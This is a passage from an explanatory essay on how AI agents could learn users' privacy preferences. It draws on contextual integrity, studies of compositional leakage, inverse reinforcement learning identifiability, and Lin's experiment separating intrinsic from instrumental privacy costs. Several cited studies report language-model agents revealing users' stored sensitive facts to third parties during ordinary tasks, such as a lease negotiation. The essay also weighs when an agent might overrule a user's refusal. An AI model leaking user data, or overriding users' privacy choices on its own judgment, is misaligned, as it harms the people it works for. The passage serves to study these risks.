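For an agent that discloses data repeatedly, C therefore has to include what the recipient already knows about the user. The theory of contextual integrity can accommodate this. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses the theory's norms in a formal logic where they can depend on past and future actions. In practice, the agent can record what it has told each recipient, but it can only estimate what they have learned elsewhere.

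The record should also include refusals, because they can be informative. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated long series of conversations between an assistant and users played by a language model. The rate of declining to discuss health insurance was 14 percentage points higher among uninsured users than among insured users. After a refusal, a model guessing the users' attributes shifted towards "not covered". Withholding information may therefore also reduce a user's privacy, whereas in Krause and Horvitz's formula it leaves the recipient's knowledge unchanged.

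Even with a complete record of the past, the agent needs to plan over a sequence of disclosures and not just score each one, because a disclosure now increases the privacy loss from later ones. Suppose the office worker's age group will be worth 0.9 bits in tomorrow's search. Sharing gender today gains 0.2, but it raises the privacy loss from sharing the age group tomorrow to 1, so the age group is no longer worth sharing. Waiting and sharing only the age group gains 0.4.

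### Agents that accumulate and combine data

Several experiments with language-model agents show how harmless disclosures combine. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one agent holds customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Someone who queries all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. Patil and colleagues call this *compositional privacy leakage*. They represent the questioner's knowledge as what the questioner knew at the start plus the history of questions and answers, which is roughly what C was missing above.

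They then tested whether giving agents the history of past queries helped them block harmful combinations. GPT-5, which already had a list of the sensitive combinations, blocked 75.9% of the attempts without the history and 92.1% with it, while its success on harmless requests barely changed. But the smaller Qwen3-32B did worse with the history, falling from 35.8% to 29.8%. The history helps only if the agent can work out what the queries reveal together.

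An agent can also combine the pieces itself. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. The agent later finds a directory entry showing that the code refers to a counselling programme. None of these records looks sensitive when the agent stores it. In 288 synthetic cases of this kind, agents with six different memory systems stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases while doing ordinary tasks that didn't require it. An agent given the entire history did so in 22.9% of cases.

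Yang and colleagues also removed the names and identifiers that linked the records. In cases where the sensitive service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. Much of the risk came from the links between the records, which a sum of separate sensitivities can't represent. Some rewards used to train agents have the same weakness. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier rewards check an agent's output against lists of sensitive items. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy research, concludes that controls on individual steps address disclosure by composition less than any other kind.

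Disclosures can also accumulate without anyone combining them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) gave language models roughly 147 facts about each of ten fictional users and had the models write messages on the users' behalf. In one case, a model negotiating a lease told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. After one task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts that it should sometimes have withheld. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each task.

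This measure can only rise with use, because it counts a fact as leaked if the model ever reveals it in the wrong place. A 0.25% chance of a leak in each of 40 tasks would bring it to about 9.5%. The result therefore shows how small error rates add up, but not that each further leak does more harm. It also doesn't measure any particular user's reward. GPT-5 labelled disclosures as appropriate or inappropriate by playing three types of people with different attitudes to privacy, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that much of the released dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

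Leaks can slow over time. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counts both the total number of protected facts disclosed and the number disclosed for the first time at each stage. Across 970 runs of up to 20 turns, 188 of the 311 first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns and only 69 in the last ten. The paper finds no evidence of sustained accumulation. But it doesn't weight disclosures by how harmful they are, and if harm rises in the way Krause and Horvitz suggest, a few late disclosures could do more harm than many early ones.

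## What unlimited answers to permission requests could reveal

More answers would narrow an agent's estimates, but some ambiguities would remain no matter how many it received. Imagine a user who gets the same few permission requests forever. One service asks for their location to suggest restaurants, and another asks for their health data to suggest recipes. The user's reward is fixed, the screens never change, and each service deletes the data after use, so no disclosure affects a later one. The agent eventually knows exactly how often the user agrees to each request, so it can forecast the next answer as well as anyone could. But its conclusions about the reward still depend on how it assumes the user chooses.

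### Size and level

If the user never makes a mistake, they give the same answer to the same request every time. An unbroken run of "Allow" shows that sharing their location gives them a higher reward than withholding it. But a gap of 0.01 between the two rewards would produce the same run as a gap of 100. With more options, such as sharing only the neighbourhood, the agent can work out how the user ranks them but not how far apart their rewards are.

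An agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes when it can't be sure what a disclosure will lead to. Suppose a new service brings the user a free meal half the time and a stream of spam, worth −10, the other half. Refusing is worth 0. The user ranks the meal first, refusing second and the spam last whether the meal is worth 9 or 11, but the service is worth using only if the meal is worth more than 10. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use an example of this form in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) to show that error-free choices between outcomes can be consistent with opposite decisions about a risk.

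A user who makes mistakes reveals more than one who makes none, provided the mistakes follow the logit model, because their frequency then depends on the size of the gap. If the user shares their location in 88% of requests, b times the gap is about 2. But as in the lunch example, the agent learns only the product, so it can't distinguish a gap of 2 with b = 1 from a gap of 1 with b = 2.

This can change what the agent should do. Suppose the service requires the user to confirm each disclosure, and the interruption reduces the user's reward by 1.5. If the gap is 2, asking changes the user's reward by 0.88 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.26 on average. If the gap is 1, the average change is 0.88 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.62. The agent should ask in the first case and withhold the location without asking in the second, but it cannot learn which case it is in from further answers to the same request.

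The problem arises because the agent did not learn the 1.5 from this user's choices. If it had learned the penalty for interruptions that way, with the same b, it would know b times that penalty, which is 1.5 if b = 1 and 3 if b = 2. It could then compare this with the 2 it learned for sharing and make the right decision without knowing b. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken the scale of a reward function to a choice between dollars and cents. The comparison holds as long as every quantity in the decision is on the same scale. An agent that combines a learned reward with a penalty set by its designer, or with another user's reward, needs a way to convert between their scales.

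One way to tell the two users apart is to add something of known value to the request. If sharing the location carried a fee of 1.5 units, the user with a gap of 2 would still share it 62% of the time, and the user with a gap of 1 only 27%.

Even if the agent knows b, it can't learn the level of the reward within a context. Sharing and withholding could be worth +2 and 0, or −1 and −3, as for the user whose app stops working without their location. Both cases favor sharing by 2, so the level doesn't matter for the location request itself. It does matter if the agent could use another restaurant service that never asks for the location and is worth 0 to the user. The agent should then stay with the original service in the first case and switch in the second. Letting the user choose between the services would help to tell the cases apart, because that choice depends on the levels.

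### Noise that differs between requests

Suppose the user shares their health data 73% of the time and their location 88% of the time. The products of b and the gap are then 1 for health data and 2 for location. If b is the same for both requests, the gap for location is twice the gap for health data, and the agent can learn this ratio without knowing b.

But b may well differ. The user may find requests for health data harder to judge, or their answers may depend on more circumstances that the agent hasn't recorded. If b is 1 for health data and 2 for location, both gaps are 1. If b is instead 0.5 for health data, the gap for health data is 2, and the user gains more from sharing it than from sharing location, even though they share it less often. An agent that could make only one of the two requests might then choose the wrong one.

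Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result that covers this case. An agent that assumes logit choices with a single b still learns which action is best in each situation, as long as the user takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. It may misjudge how the other actions compare. So with unlimited answers and a b that varies between requests, the agent can trust the sign of each gap but not its size relative to the other gaps.

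Even the sign of the estimated gap between sharing and withholding depends on an assumption about the noise. Suppose sharing is better for the user by 1, but they misjudge the gap by −2 with probability 0.6, perhaps because of a vague worry, and by +3 with probability 0.4, perhaps because they are hungry. These errors average zero, but the user perceives the gap as −1 in 60% of requests and +4 in the rest, so they refuse 60% of requests. The logit model would estimate b times the gap as −0.41, and more data would only make the agent more confident that the user prefers to withhold.

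The same answers could also come from a user who makes no errors. Perhaps sharing is worth −1 on six days out of ten and +4 on the others, depending on something that the agent's C leaves out. The average is +1, as before. If the agent always shared without asking, the user would gain 1 per request under either explanation. If the user decided each time, with no penalty for asking, they would gain 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 per request if their refusals were mistakes, but 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 if they had good reasons for them. The agent should therefore overrule the user if the refusals are mistakes and defer to them otherwise, but the answers don't show which explanation is correct.

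Designers can rule out the reversal by assuming that the noise is symmetric, so that an error of +2, for example, is as likely as an error of −2. The more frequent answer is then the better one. The logit model makes this assumption for yes-or-no requests, but designers can't confirm it from the answers, since any rate of sharing fits some logit user.

### What response times add

A permission screen can also record how long the user takes to answer. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed in *Time Will Tell* that response times can help reveal preferences even when the distribution of errors is unknown. They assume that errors average zero and that people answer faster when the difference between the options seems larger to them.

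Under their condition, sharing is better if, within every possible time limit, the user has allowed the request at least as often as they have refused it. They reason that a quick answer indicates a large perceived difference. If the condition holds, then for any given amount, sharing looks better by at least that amount at least as often as withholding does. The average perceived difference must therefore favour sharing, and because the errors average zero, the true difference must favour it too.

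In the skewed example, suppose the user takes one second to answer when the gap looks like +4 and four seconds when it looks like −1. Within two seconds, they have allowed 40% of requests and refused none. Within five seconds, they have allowed 40% and refused 60%. Allowing is more common at two seconds and refusing is more common at five, so the condition doesn't hold for either answer. The agent therefore shouldn't infer a preference for withholding from the 60%. But this doesn't show that the user is better off sharing. If a one-second answer indicated a gap of only +1.2, the average gap would be 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.12, and withholding would be better.

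The condition cannot overturn the majority answer. With a long enough limit, the comparison is between the total numbers of "Allow" and "Don't allow", so only the more frequent answer can be ahead at every limit. Response times can confirm what the majority suggests or show that this conclusion needs further assumptions.

Only data can establish how often they would confirm it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the standard random-utility models in economics always produce data that meet the condition. So do the standard *drift-diffusion* models in psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. They also showed that if the noise is symmetric, response times reveal more, including preferences between options the person has never chosen between. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair of options, an observer can predict how often the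 person would choose each option in such a pair.

The weak point for permission requests is the link between how fast someone answers and how strong their preference is. Someone may answer slowly because the notice is long or their train is arriving, and quickly because they have stopped reading notices. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times in surveys to flag cases where the usual analysis is inadequate and to measure biases in how people respond. A similar check might help an agent decide which permission records to trust.

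### When a disclosure has later effects

Now suppose that the restaurant service keeps the location until the next day. A "yes" then commits the user to whatever follows, and the agent has to infer two rewards from it, x for today and y for tomorrow. If the user gives tomorrow's reward half the weight of today's (a *discount factor* of γ = 0.5) and withholding is worth 0 on both days, then sharing is worth x + 0.5y.

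When Ng and Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they showed that many reward functions fit any observed behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake. Their theorem describes all of them through a set of inequalities, which state that no single change of action would have brought the person more. Here there is just one inequality. If an error-free user always shares, any x and y will do as long as x + 0.5y is at least 0. That includes x = y = 0, since someone who doesn't care what happens might as well share. Logit answers narrow this down. If b is known to be 1 and the user shares 88% of the time, x + 0.5y must equal 2, but infinitely many pairs still satisfy that. Two of them are:

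| Reward function | Today (x) | Tomorrow (y) | Value of sharing | If the service deletes the location today | If tomorrow counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow payoff | −1 | +6 | +2 | −1 | +5 |
| Quick payoff | +5 | −6 | +2 | +5 | −1 |

The user would answer the request in the same way whether the payoff is slow (unease today but excellent suggestions tomorrow) or quick (a good lunch today but irritating adverts tomorrow).

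The change from one row to the other is an example of *reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It assigns each state a number, called its potential. Each step earns a bonus equal to the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves. In the example, the potential is 12 when the service holds the location and 0 otherwise. Sharing today earns a bonus of 0.5 × 12 − 0 = 6, which turns −1 into +5. Tomorrow's step earns 0 − 12 = −12, which turns +6 into −6. The bonuses cancel after discounting, so the choice stays the same.

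Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that shaping never changes which behaviour is best, even if the environment changes. The two reward functions call for opposite answers in the deletion column only because the +5 is wrongly treated as the value of sharing whatever happens next. If the service deletes the location immediately, the user never reaches the state with a potential of 12, so they don't earn the bonus of 6. The past answers contain no information about disclosures followed by deletion, because there haven't been any.

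Skalse and Abate proved that if the agent knows b, the discount factor and how the environment works, unlimited logit choices determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is shaping. The other, which they call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a service leaks the user's data. Sharing could be worth +3 with or without a leak, or it could be worth −15 with a leak and +5 without one. The expected value is +3 in both cases, so the user's answers would be the same. If the risk of a leak rose to 30%, the expected value would stay at +3 for the first reward function but fall to −1 for the second.

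Neither kind of change affects how any two *policies*, or complete plans of behaviour, compare in the original environment, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as that environment stays the same. An agent could rank every policy correctly without knowing how the user values each step. If the user never made errors, however, the agent would learn which policies are best but, outside very simple cases, not how the rest compare.

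Skalse and Abate showed that there is no guarantee once the environment changes, however small the change. Suppose the risk of a leak rises from 10% to 11%, and a leak is worth −1,000 and no leak about +114. The expected value is still +3 at 10%, but about −8 at 11%. A guarantee in their sense has to hold even for rewards this large. If the agent can safely assume that no single outcome is worth more than 20 units either way, a change of one percentage point can alter the expected value by at most 0.4.

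### Changing the environment on purpose

Amin and Singh argue that only part of this ambiguity is inevitable. They call it *representational* when the reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. In their setting, this covers multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them. Representational ambiguity also arises because a constant reward function fits any behaviour. They call the ambiguity *experimental* when the reward functions happen to agree only in the environment where the observer watched.

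A maze illustrates the second kind. Someone always takes the shortest path to a square x, and on some routes passes a square y. They may value only x, or they may also value y a little and choose a path that includes it. Moving the walls shows which is true. Watching the person in a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 shows that they will sometimes settle for y. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 on average.

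Amin and Singh also proved that an observer who can design any environment needs few of them. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering direct choices. For each remaining state, the observer offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. If the person is indifferent at a 70% chance of the best, the state's value lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty for every state at once. The gambles also solve the problem of the error-free user, whose choices between certain outcomes reveal only a ranking.

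An agent requesting permission could do the equivalent of moving a wall by repeating the same request with a promise of immediate deletion. In the table above, the user with the slow payoff would usually refuse, and the user with the quick payoff would nearly always accept. However, Amin and Singh assume that a person's reward for each state stays the same when the environment changes. A promise of deletion changes the terms of the flow, and therefore C, so the user may also feel differently about today's disclosure. The experiment helps only if the agent can assume that some part of the reward stays the same.

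### Harms that arrive late

A disclosure may cause harm months or years later, so a user's answers also depend on how they weigh the future. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes *exponential discounting*, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Evidence from the behavioural sciences better fits *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

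Hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership, but the same numbers could describe a user who wants to delete an old account. Starting the process has a reward of −1 today, filling in the forms has a reward of −16 tomorrow, and being rid of the account has a reward of 30 the day after. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 today. Tomorrow, finishing it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the user would rather stop.

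Their behavior depends on how they deal with this conflict. A user who sticks to the original plan deletes the account, one who doesn't foresee the change of mind starts the process and abandons it, and one who does foresee it never starts. An agent that observed this last user might infer that they don't mind the account, even though they have the same reward function as the user who deleted it.

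Suppose the agent knows exactly how the user discounts and handles such conflicts. Skalse and Abate proved that unlimited choices still don't identify the reward function well enough to find the best policy under a different way of discounting. This holds in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, provided the two ways of discounting give different weight to the next step. As the last column of the table shows, if the agent gave tomorrow full weight, sharing would be worth +5 with the slow payoff and −1 with the quick payoff, even though the user would give the same answers in both cases.

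This matters to an agent that treats the user's impatience as a mistake and tries to protect them from delayed harms. Such an agent needs to know how much of the reward comes later, which it can't learn from the answers to one kind of request. An agent that only tries to decide as the user would doesn't need this information.

### Judging whole episodes

The user could compare records of what the agent did instead of answering requests. Knox and colleagues studied what such comparisons identify under two models of how people choose. In the usual model, people tend to prefer the record with the higher total reward. In the alternative, they tend to prefer the one with less *regret*, meaning that its decisions came closer to the best ones available.

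For example, in one episode the assistant gives a shop the user's home address for a discount worth 5. Nothing bad has happened yet, but the shop is about to sell the address. In the other, the assistant spends a tedious minute, worth −1, closing an account before its operator can sell the data. The first episode has the higher sum, but the second has less regret if closing the account was the best thing to do and giving out the address was not.

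Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even if the user makes no mistakes and the discount factor is unknown. Comparisons based on summed rewards may not identify one. If all the episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison, so the agent can't tell whether an extra permission question is worth −1 or +1 to the user. When it later plans conversations of varying length, a value of −1 makes it finish as soon as possible, and a value of +1 makes it keep asking. If each episode is a single step, the comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor.

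What the same kind of data can identify depends on how the user compares options, so a designer can't get the better result just by assuming regret. Knox and colleagues found some support for that assumption. In a delivery game on a grid, the regret model predicted the preferences of paid online workers better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. But they point out that the model requires people to recognize good decisions, which people are less likely to do when they know little about the subject. Players of the grid game could see what lay ahead, whereas users often don't know what a company will do with their data.

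### When the choice model is slightly wrong

So far the agent's choice model has usually been exactly right, but no model of a person is. An inexact model would be tolerable if small errors in it caused only small errors in the learned reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) examine when this holds in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the error in a learned reward function on a scale from 0, when it ranks all policies correctly, to 1, when it ranks them in the opposite order.

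An incorrect b does not affect the error on this scale. If the agent assumes that b is 2 when it is 1, it infers rewards half as large as the true ones, but the ranking stays the same. However, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5 if the agent's discount factor or model of the environment is even slightly wrong, or if the user's choices differ slightly from those the logit model predicts. For example, with b = 1 and a gap of +0.01, the logit model predicts that the user shares 50.25% of the time. If they actually share 49.75% of the time, the agent infers a gap of −0.01. This reverses the ranking, so the error is 1, the highest possible.

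Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning should be used with caution to find out what people want. The examples suggest that the danger is smaller than the theorems imply, at least for permissions. Acting on the wrong sign in the last example leaves the user 0.01 worse off per request. The large errors from a slightly wrong discount factor come from extreme rewards that nearly cancel out, like those in the leak example. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of these results, but the designer would have to be sure the limits didn't exclude the true one.

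Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023). They also found that tiny, carefully chosen deviations in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they proved that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model if the likelihood of the data is *strongly log-concave*, which roughly means that it falls away steeply on either side of the best estimate. For logit answers to a single request, this holds when the user says both yes and no fairly often. If the agent puts the sharing rate at 51% instead of 50%, its estimate of b times the gap changes by 0.04, but if it puts the rate at 99.9% instead of 99%, the estimate changes by 2.3. Small mistakes in the model therefore distort the estimated size of a gap most for requests that the user nearly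 always answers the same way.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether this condition normally holds, and that they assume a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely the case. They also criticize measuring error as the numerical distance between the two reward functions. By that measure, gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same, while gaps of 1 and 100 are far apart, although both of the latter favour sharing. The better measure depends on what the agent has to decide. If it is choosing between sharing and withholding, only the sign matters. If it is deciding whether to interrupt the user at a penalty of 1.5, the difference between 1 and 100 is crucial, and the difference between +0.01 and −0.01 is irrelevant.

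Mistakes about the user's options can matter as much as mistakes about how they choose. Suppose the user refuses to share their location because they find it easy to type in the neighbourhood themselves. An agent that thinks refusing means doing without nearby suggestions will greatly overestimate how much the user minds sharing. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) that such errors can be catastrophic. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human Irrationality* (2021) that a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. The designer still needs evidence about how people choose, which is harder to get when people depart from the model because of a bias of unknown size.

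### Assumptions and what they identify

| What the agent can assume | What unlimited answers identify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Which option is better | The size of the gap |
| Logit choices, one unknown b | The sign of each gap, and how the gaps compare | Gaps in outside units, and the level within each context |
| Logit choices, known b | The gaps | The level within each context |
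| Logit choices, b differs between requests | The sign of each gap | How the gaps compare |
| Errors that average zero, with no known shape | How often the user shares | The sign of the gap |
| The same, plus faster answers when the difference seems larger | The sign, if one answer is ahead at every time limit | The sign in other cases, and the size |
| Later effects, no mistakes, known discounting and environment | The best policies in that environment | Usually, how the other policies compare |
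| Later effects, logit choices, known b, exponential discounting and environment | The ranking of all policies in that environment | How reward divides between steps and outcomes, and so what to do if the environment or discounting changes |
| No mistakes, any environment on offer, and a reward that stays fixed | The reward, apart from its scale and level | Scale and level |
| Comparisons of equally long episodes by sum of rewards | At most, the reward apart from a constant per step | Whether a longer episode is better |
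| Comparisons of episodes by regret | The best policies | Whether people really compare episodes this way |

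## Separating dislike of disclosure from fear of its consequences

A driver may refuse to let a car insurer track them because they dislike being watched, or because they often speed and expect a higher premium. The first motive is an *intrinsic* preference for privacy and the second an *instrumental* one. The distinction goes back to *Privacy and Malfeasance* (Becker, 1980), which argued that people object to invasions of privacy both because they value privacy in itself and because it helps them get away with crimes. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2022) measures the two motives separately in an experiment.

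In Lin's model, a company offers to pay someone for a piece of data, and they share it if

P − c − ΔT > 0

- P is the payment, which is the same whatever the data reveal.
- c is the intrinsic preference, or how much the person minds the company having the data even if nothing follows from it.
- ΔT is the economic loss the person expects from being known. It equals what they expect to get from the company if they withhold the data, minus what they expect if they share.

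Suppose a shop gives a $5 discount to customers it knows nothing about, $2 to those it knows are wealthy, and $8 to those it knows are students. ΔT is then $3 for a wealthy customer and −$3 for a student, who gets a larger discount when the shop knows.

If the person's expectations are correct, the left-hand side of the formula is the gap between the rewards for sharing and withholding, measured in dollars. Two users can have the same gap for different reasons:

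| User | c | ΔT | Gap at $2 | Gap at $4 | Gap at $2 with no economic consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes disclosure | 3 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Fears the consequence | 0 | 3 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Both users refuse $2 and accept $4. Offering them other amounts would not tell them apart, because their answers depend only on the sum of c and ΔT. But if the company stops using the data to set prices, only the second user will accept $2. An agent that had learned a single privacy cost of 3 from their refusals would keep withholding the data of the second user, who would miss out on $2 each time. If the agent had attributed all refusals to fear of higher prices, it would start sharing the first user's data and leave them $1 worse off. A reward fitted to refusals alone is therefore unreliable when the company changes how it uses the data.

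### An experiment that switches the consequences on and off

To separate the two terms, Lin had to vary ΔT and hold everything else constant. She also had to know what the people who refused were withholding, since ΔT depends on it.

Her experiment therefore had two stages. In the first, members of an online survey panel answered what looked like ordinary market research about smartwatches. It included questions about their plans to buy digital devices and about personal details such as income and children, which they could decline to answer. In the second stage, they learned that a smartwatch maker wanted their answers, and they ticked the items they were willing to share. They could not change their earlier answers, so Lin could see the data even of people who refused to share it with the company.

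She randomly varied three things in the second stage:

- **The economic consequences.** In one arm, each item shared raised a participant's chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, whatever the item revealed. In the other, the chance also depended on the participant's income and plans to buy. The company said it was looking for high earners who intended to buy a digital device, and each step up on either scale was worth two more percentage points to those who disclosed it.
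- **The payment.** Some participants got nothing for sharing. For the rest, the gift card was worth $33 on average, so each item earned them about 33 cents in expected winnings.
- **The default.** The boxes were either all empty or all ticked at the start.

The first arm identifies c. The company was fictitious and participants had never dealt with it, so they had little reason to expect that sharing their data would affect the prices they later paid. The second arm identifies the beliefs behind ΔT by comparing how people who stood to gain and people who stood to lose reacted. Varying the payments allows both terms to be expressed in dollars. For example, if someone's log-odds of sharing are −1 without payment and each dollar adds 0.5, they need $2 to be indifferent. This is their *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which they would give up the data. Because the payment has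 a known value, Lin can express c in dollars without knowing b.

Of the 4,142 people who entered the survey, 3,406 reached the second stage. Lin kept 2,583 after removing duplicates and those who had rushed. She fitted a Bayesian logit model separately for each default. Her main results are for the participants who started with empty boxes.

### What the dollar values depend on

The average c ranged from $0.14 for gender to $2.37 for information about children, but people differed widely. Near the top of the distribution, values ranged from $2.19 to $5.08, depending on the item. (Lin calls this the 95th percentile in her introduction but the 97.5th in her table.) Some people had negative values for items such as gender, meaning they would share those items for nothing.

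These figures depend heavily on how the model treats the step from no payment to some payment. In the first arm, 36% of participants shared their income without payment and 56% shared it with payment. If the 33 cents caused all of that increase, a simple logit calculation implies that the average participant is indifferent between sharing and not sharing at about 23 cents. Lin's estimate is $1.87, eight times as much. She attributes most of the increase to the mere presence of a reward and to paid participants having heard about the gift card at the start. She estimates how much people respond to money by comparing smaller and larger gift cards, and the size of the card made much less difference. This is reasonable, because people often react more to whether there is a reward than to its size, but it means the dollar values depend partly on an assumption about psychology.

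The default mattered even more. When the boxes were already ticked, almost everyone shared everything, and the same method produced large negative values for c. The median values under the two defaults differed by $69 to $88 per item, though this estimate is very imprecise because people who started with ticked boxes hardly responded to payment. Still, Lin's c measures how people behave under a particular default, so an agent could not treat it as a fixed taste.

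### Did people understand the consequences?

Lin concludes that when a company explains its use of data plainly, people's beliefs about the consequences are correct on average. Each step up in income or purchase intent was actually worth two percentage points, and the model's estimates of what participants believed were 2.12 points for income and 1.94 for purchase intent.

The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. The 95% intervals ran from 0.11 to 3.99 for income and from 0.38 to 3.76 for purchase intent. An earlier draft of *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* says that Lin set bounds on the belief parameters in advance. If the bounds were 0 and 4, with every value in between equally likely, the model would give an average of 2 and an interval from 0.1 to 3.9 without any data. The income estimate is very close to this, and so are both estimates for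 people who started with ticked boxes. Nearly all of those people shared everything, so their choices contained almost no information about their beliefs.

The raw choices are more persuasive, at least for purchase intent. When disclosure affected the odds of winning, people who planned to buy a device disclosed their purchase plans more often, and people who didn't plan to buy did so less often. Income disclosure did not clearly change. Lin attributes this to wealthier participants gaining more from revealing their income but also minding it more, so the two motives worked against each other. The average income in the shared data did not differ significantly from that of all participants, so an agent or company that assumed people who refused to share had something to hide would have misjudged them.

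### When the fear is mistaken

ΔT is the loss a person expects, so it depends on how likely they think the harm is. Suppose the second user in the table believes there is a 50% chance that the company will charge them $6 more. Their expected loss is $3, so they refuse $2. If the real chance is 10%, the expected loss is only $0.60 and they would gain $1.40 by sharing. An agent that learned from the refusal alone would mistake the user's belief about the risk for part of what they value. It would do better to tell the user the real risk and ask again. Overruling the refusal would be unwise, because the agent's own estimate of the risk could be wrong.

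In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how much such beliefs matter. They had 610 people choose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI system would personalize using their data. Anyone who chose the personalized basket risked paying 30 coins more later. For some participants, the extra charge would result from a leak of their data to a seller's pricing algorithm. For others, who also had to share their data with the AI system, the same charge would result from a random draw.

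When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half chose the personalized basket, whatever the cause of the charge. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, 56% chose it if the charge came from a random draw. The share fell to 42% if the leak would expose their preferences, such as their attitude to risk, and to 34% if it would expose their age, gender and income.

One explanation is that people dislike leaks for reasons other than money. Participants reported stronger feelings of betrayal about a leak than about an unlucky draw. But they may also have assumed that a vague risk of a leak was close to 50%. At 50%, the personalized basket is worth 35 − 15 = 20 coins on average, the same as the standard one, so even a slight dislike of leaks would be enough to make someone choose the standard basket. At 30%, the personalized basket is worth 26 coins, and a participant who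 otherwise cared only about the average payoff would turn it down only if their dislike of leaks outweighed the 6-coin difference. Erlei and colleagues suggest that pessimism and aversion to betrayal may have worked together. If so, an agent will learn more about what a user values from a request that states the risk than from one that says only that the data "may" leak.

### From a population to one user

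Lin's method is better at describing how c varies across a population than at measuring it for one person. Each participant saw only one arm, one payment and one default, so no individual's choices can separate c from ΔT. The model predicts each person's c from characteristics such as age, race and phone, and treats whatever these don't explain as noise. These characteristics are only weakly correlated with sharing (between −0.11 and 0.13 in the arm without economic consequences). The prior also pulls their estimated effects towards zero, so the estimates understate how much people differ, as Lin acknowledges. An agent could use the population's values as a starting belief about a new user, but it would have to learn that user's own c from the user.

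The intrinsic part is also broader than its name suggests. In the dissertation version of the paper, Lin (2020) counts fear of identity theft as intrinsic because it is common to all consumers. So in practice, c includes any concern that the experiment didn't vary. Suppose the first user in the table has a c of 3 because they fear identity theft. An agent would class their objection as a matter of taste, but a company that deleted the data immediately might well persuade them to share.

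Measuring R in money is convenient because it lets an agent compare a loss of privacy with a discount or a subscription fee, but it works less well for comparing users. If two people mind a disclosure equally but a dollar matters twice as much to one of them, that person will accept half as much money. Lin's main model assumes that everyone responds equally to money. Her results hardly changed when she let the response vary, but a company that already knows its customers' incomes could not safely assume the same.

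The value a person puts on their data can depend on the form of payment. *The Price of Privacy May Depend on the Method of Payment*, from the Marketing Science Institute, describes experiments in which people valued their data more highly when they were paid in money than in goods. Suppose someone asks for either $20 or five cinema tickets in exchange for their browsing history, but would swap the tickets for $12. Their privacy cost is then $20 if measured directly in money and $12 if measured through the tickets, and an agent has no obvious reason to prefer either figure. The wording of the question can also change valuations.

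### What an agent could vary or ask

An ordinary assistant can't randomly assign economic consequences to its user. But Lin points out that a researcher can vary the consequences by known amounts and assume that people take a stable share of them into account. This is enough without removing the consequences completely, which could be difficult because customers may not believe a supermarket that promises not to use their data.

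For example, suppose a customer wants $2.50 for their shopping history when sharing it would lose them $1 in coupons, and $3.50 when it would lose them $3. An extra $2 of real loss raises their price by $1, so they count half of each loss. With no loss, their price would be $2, which is c. The calculation fails if the customer ignores small losses and overreacts to large ones.

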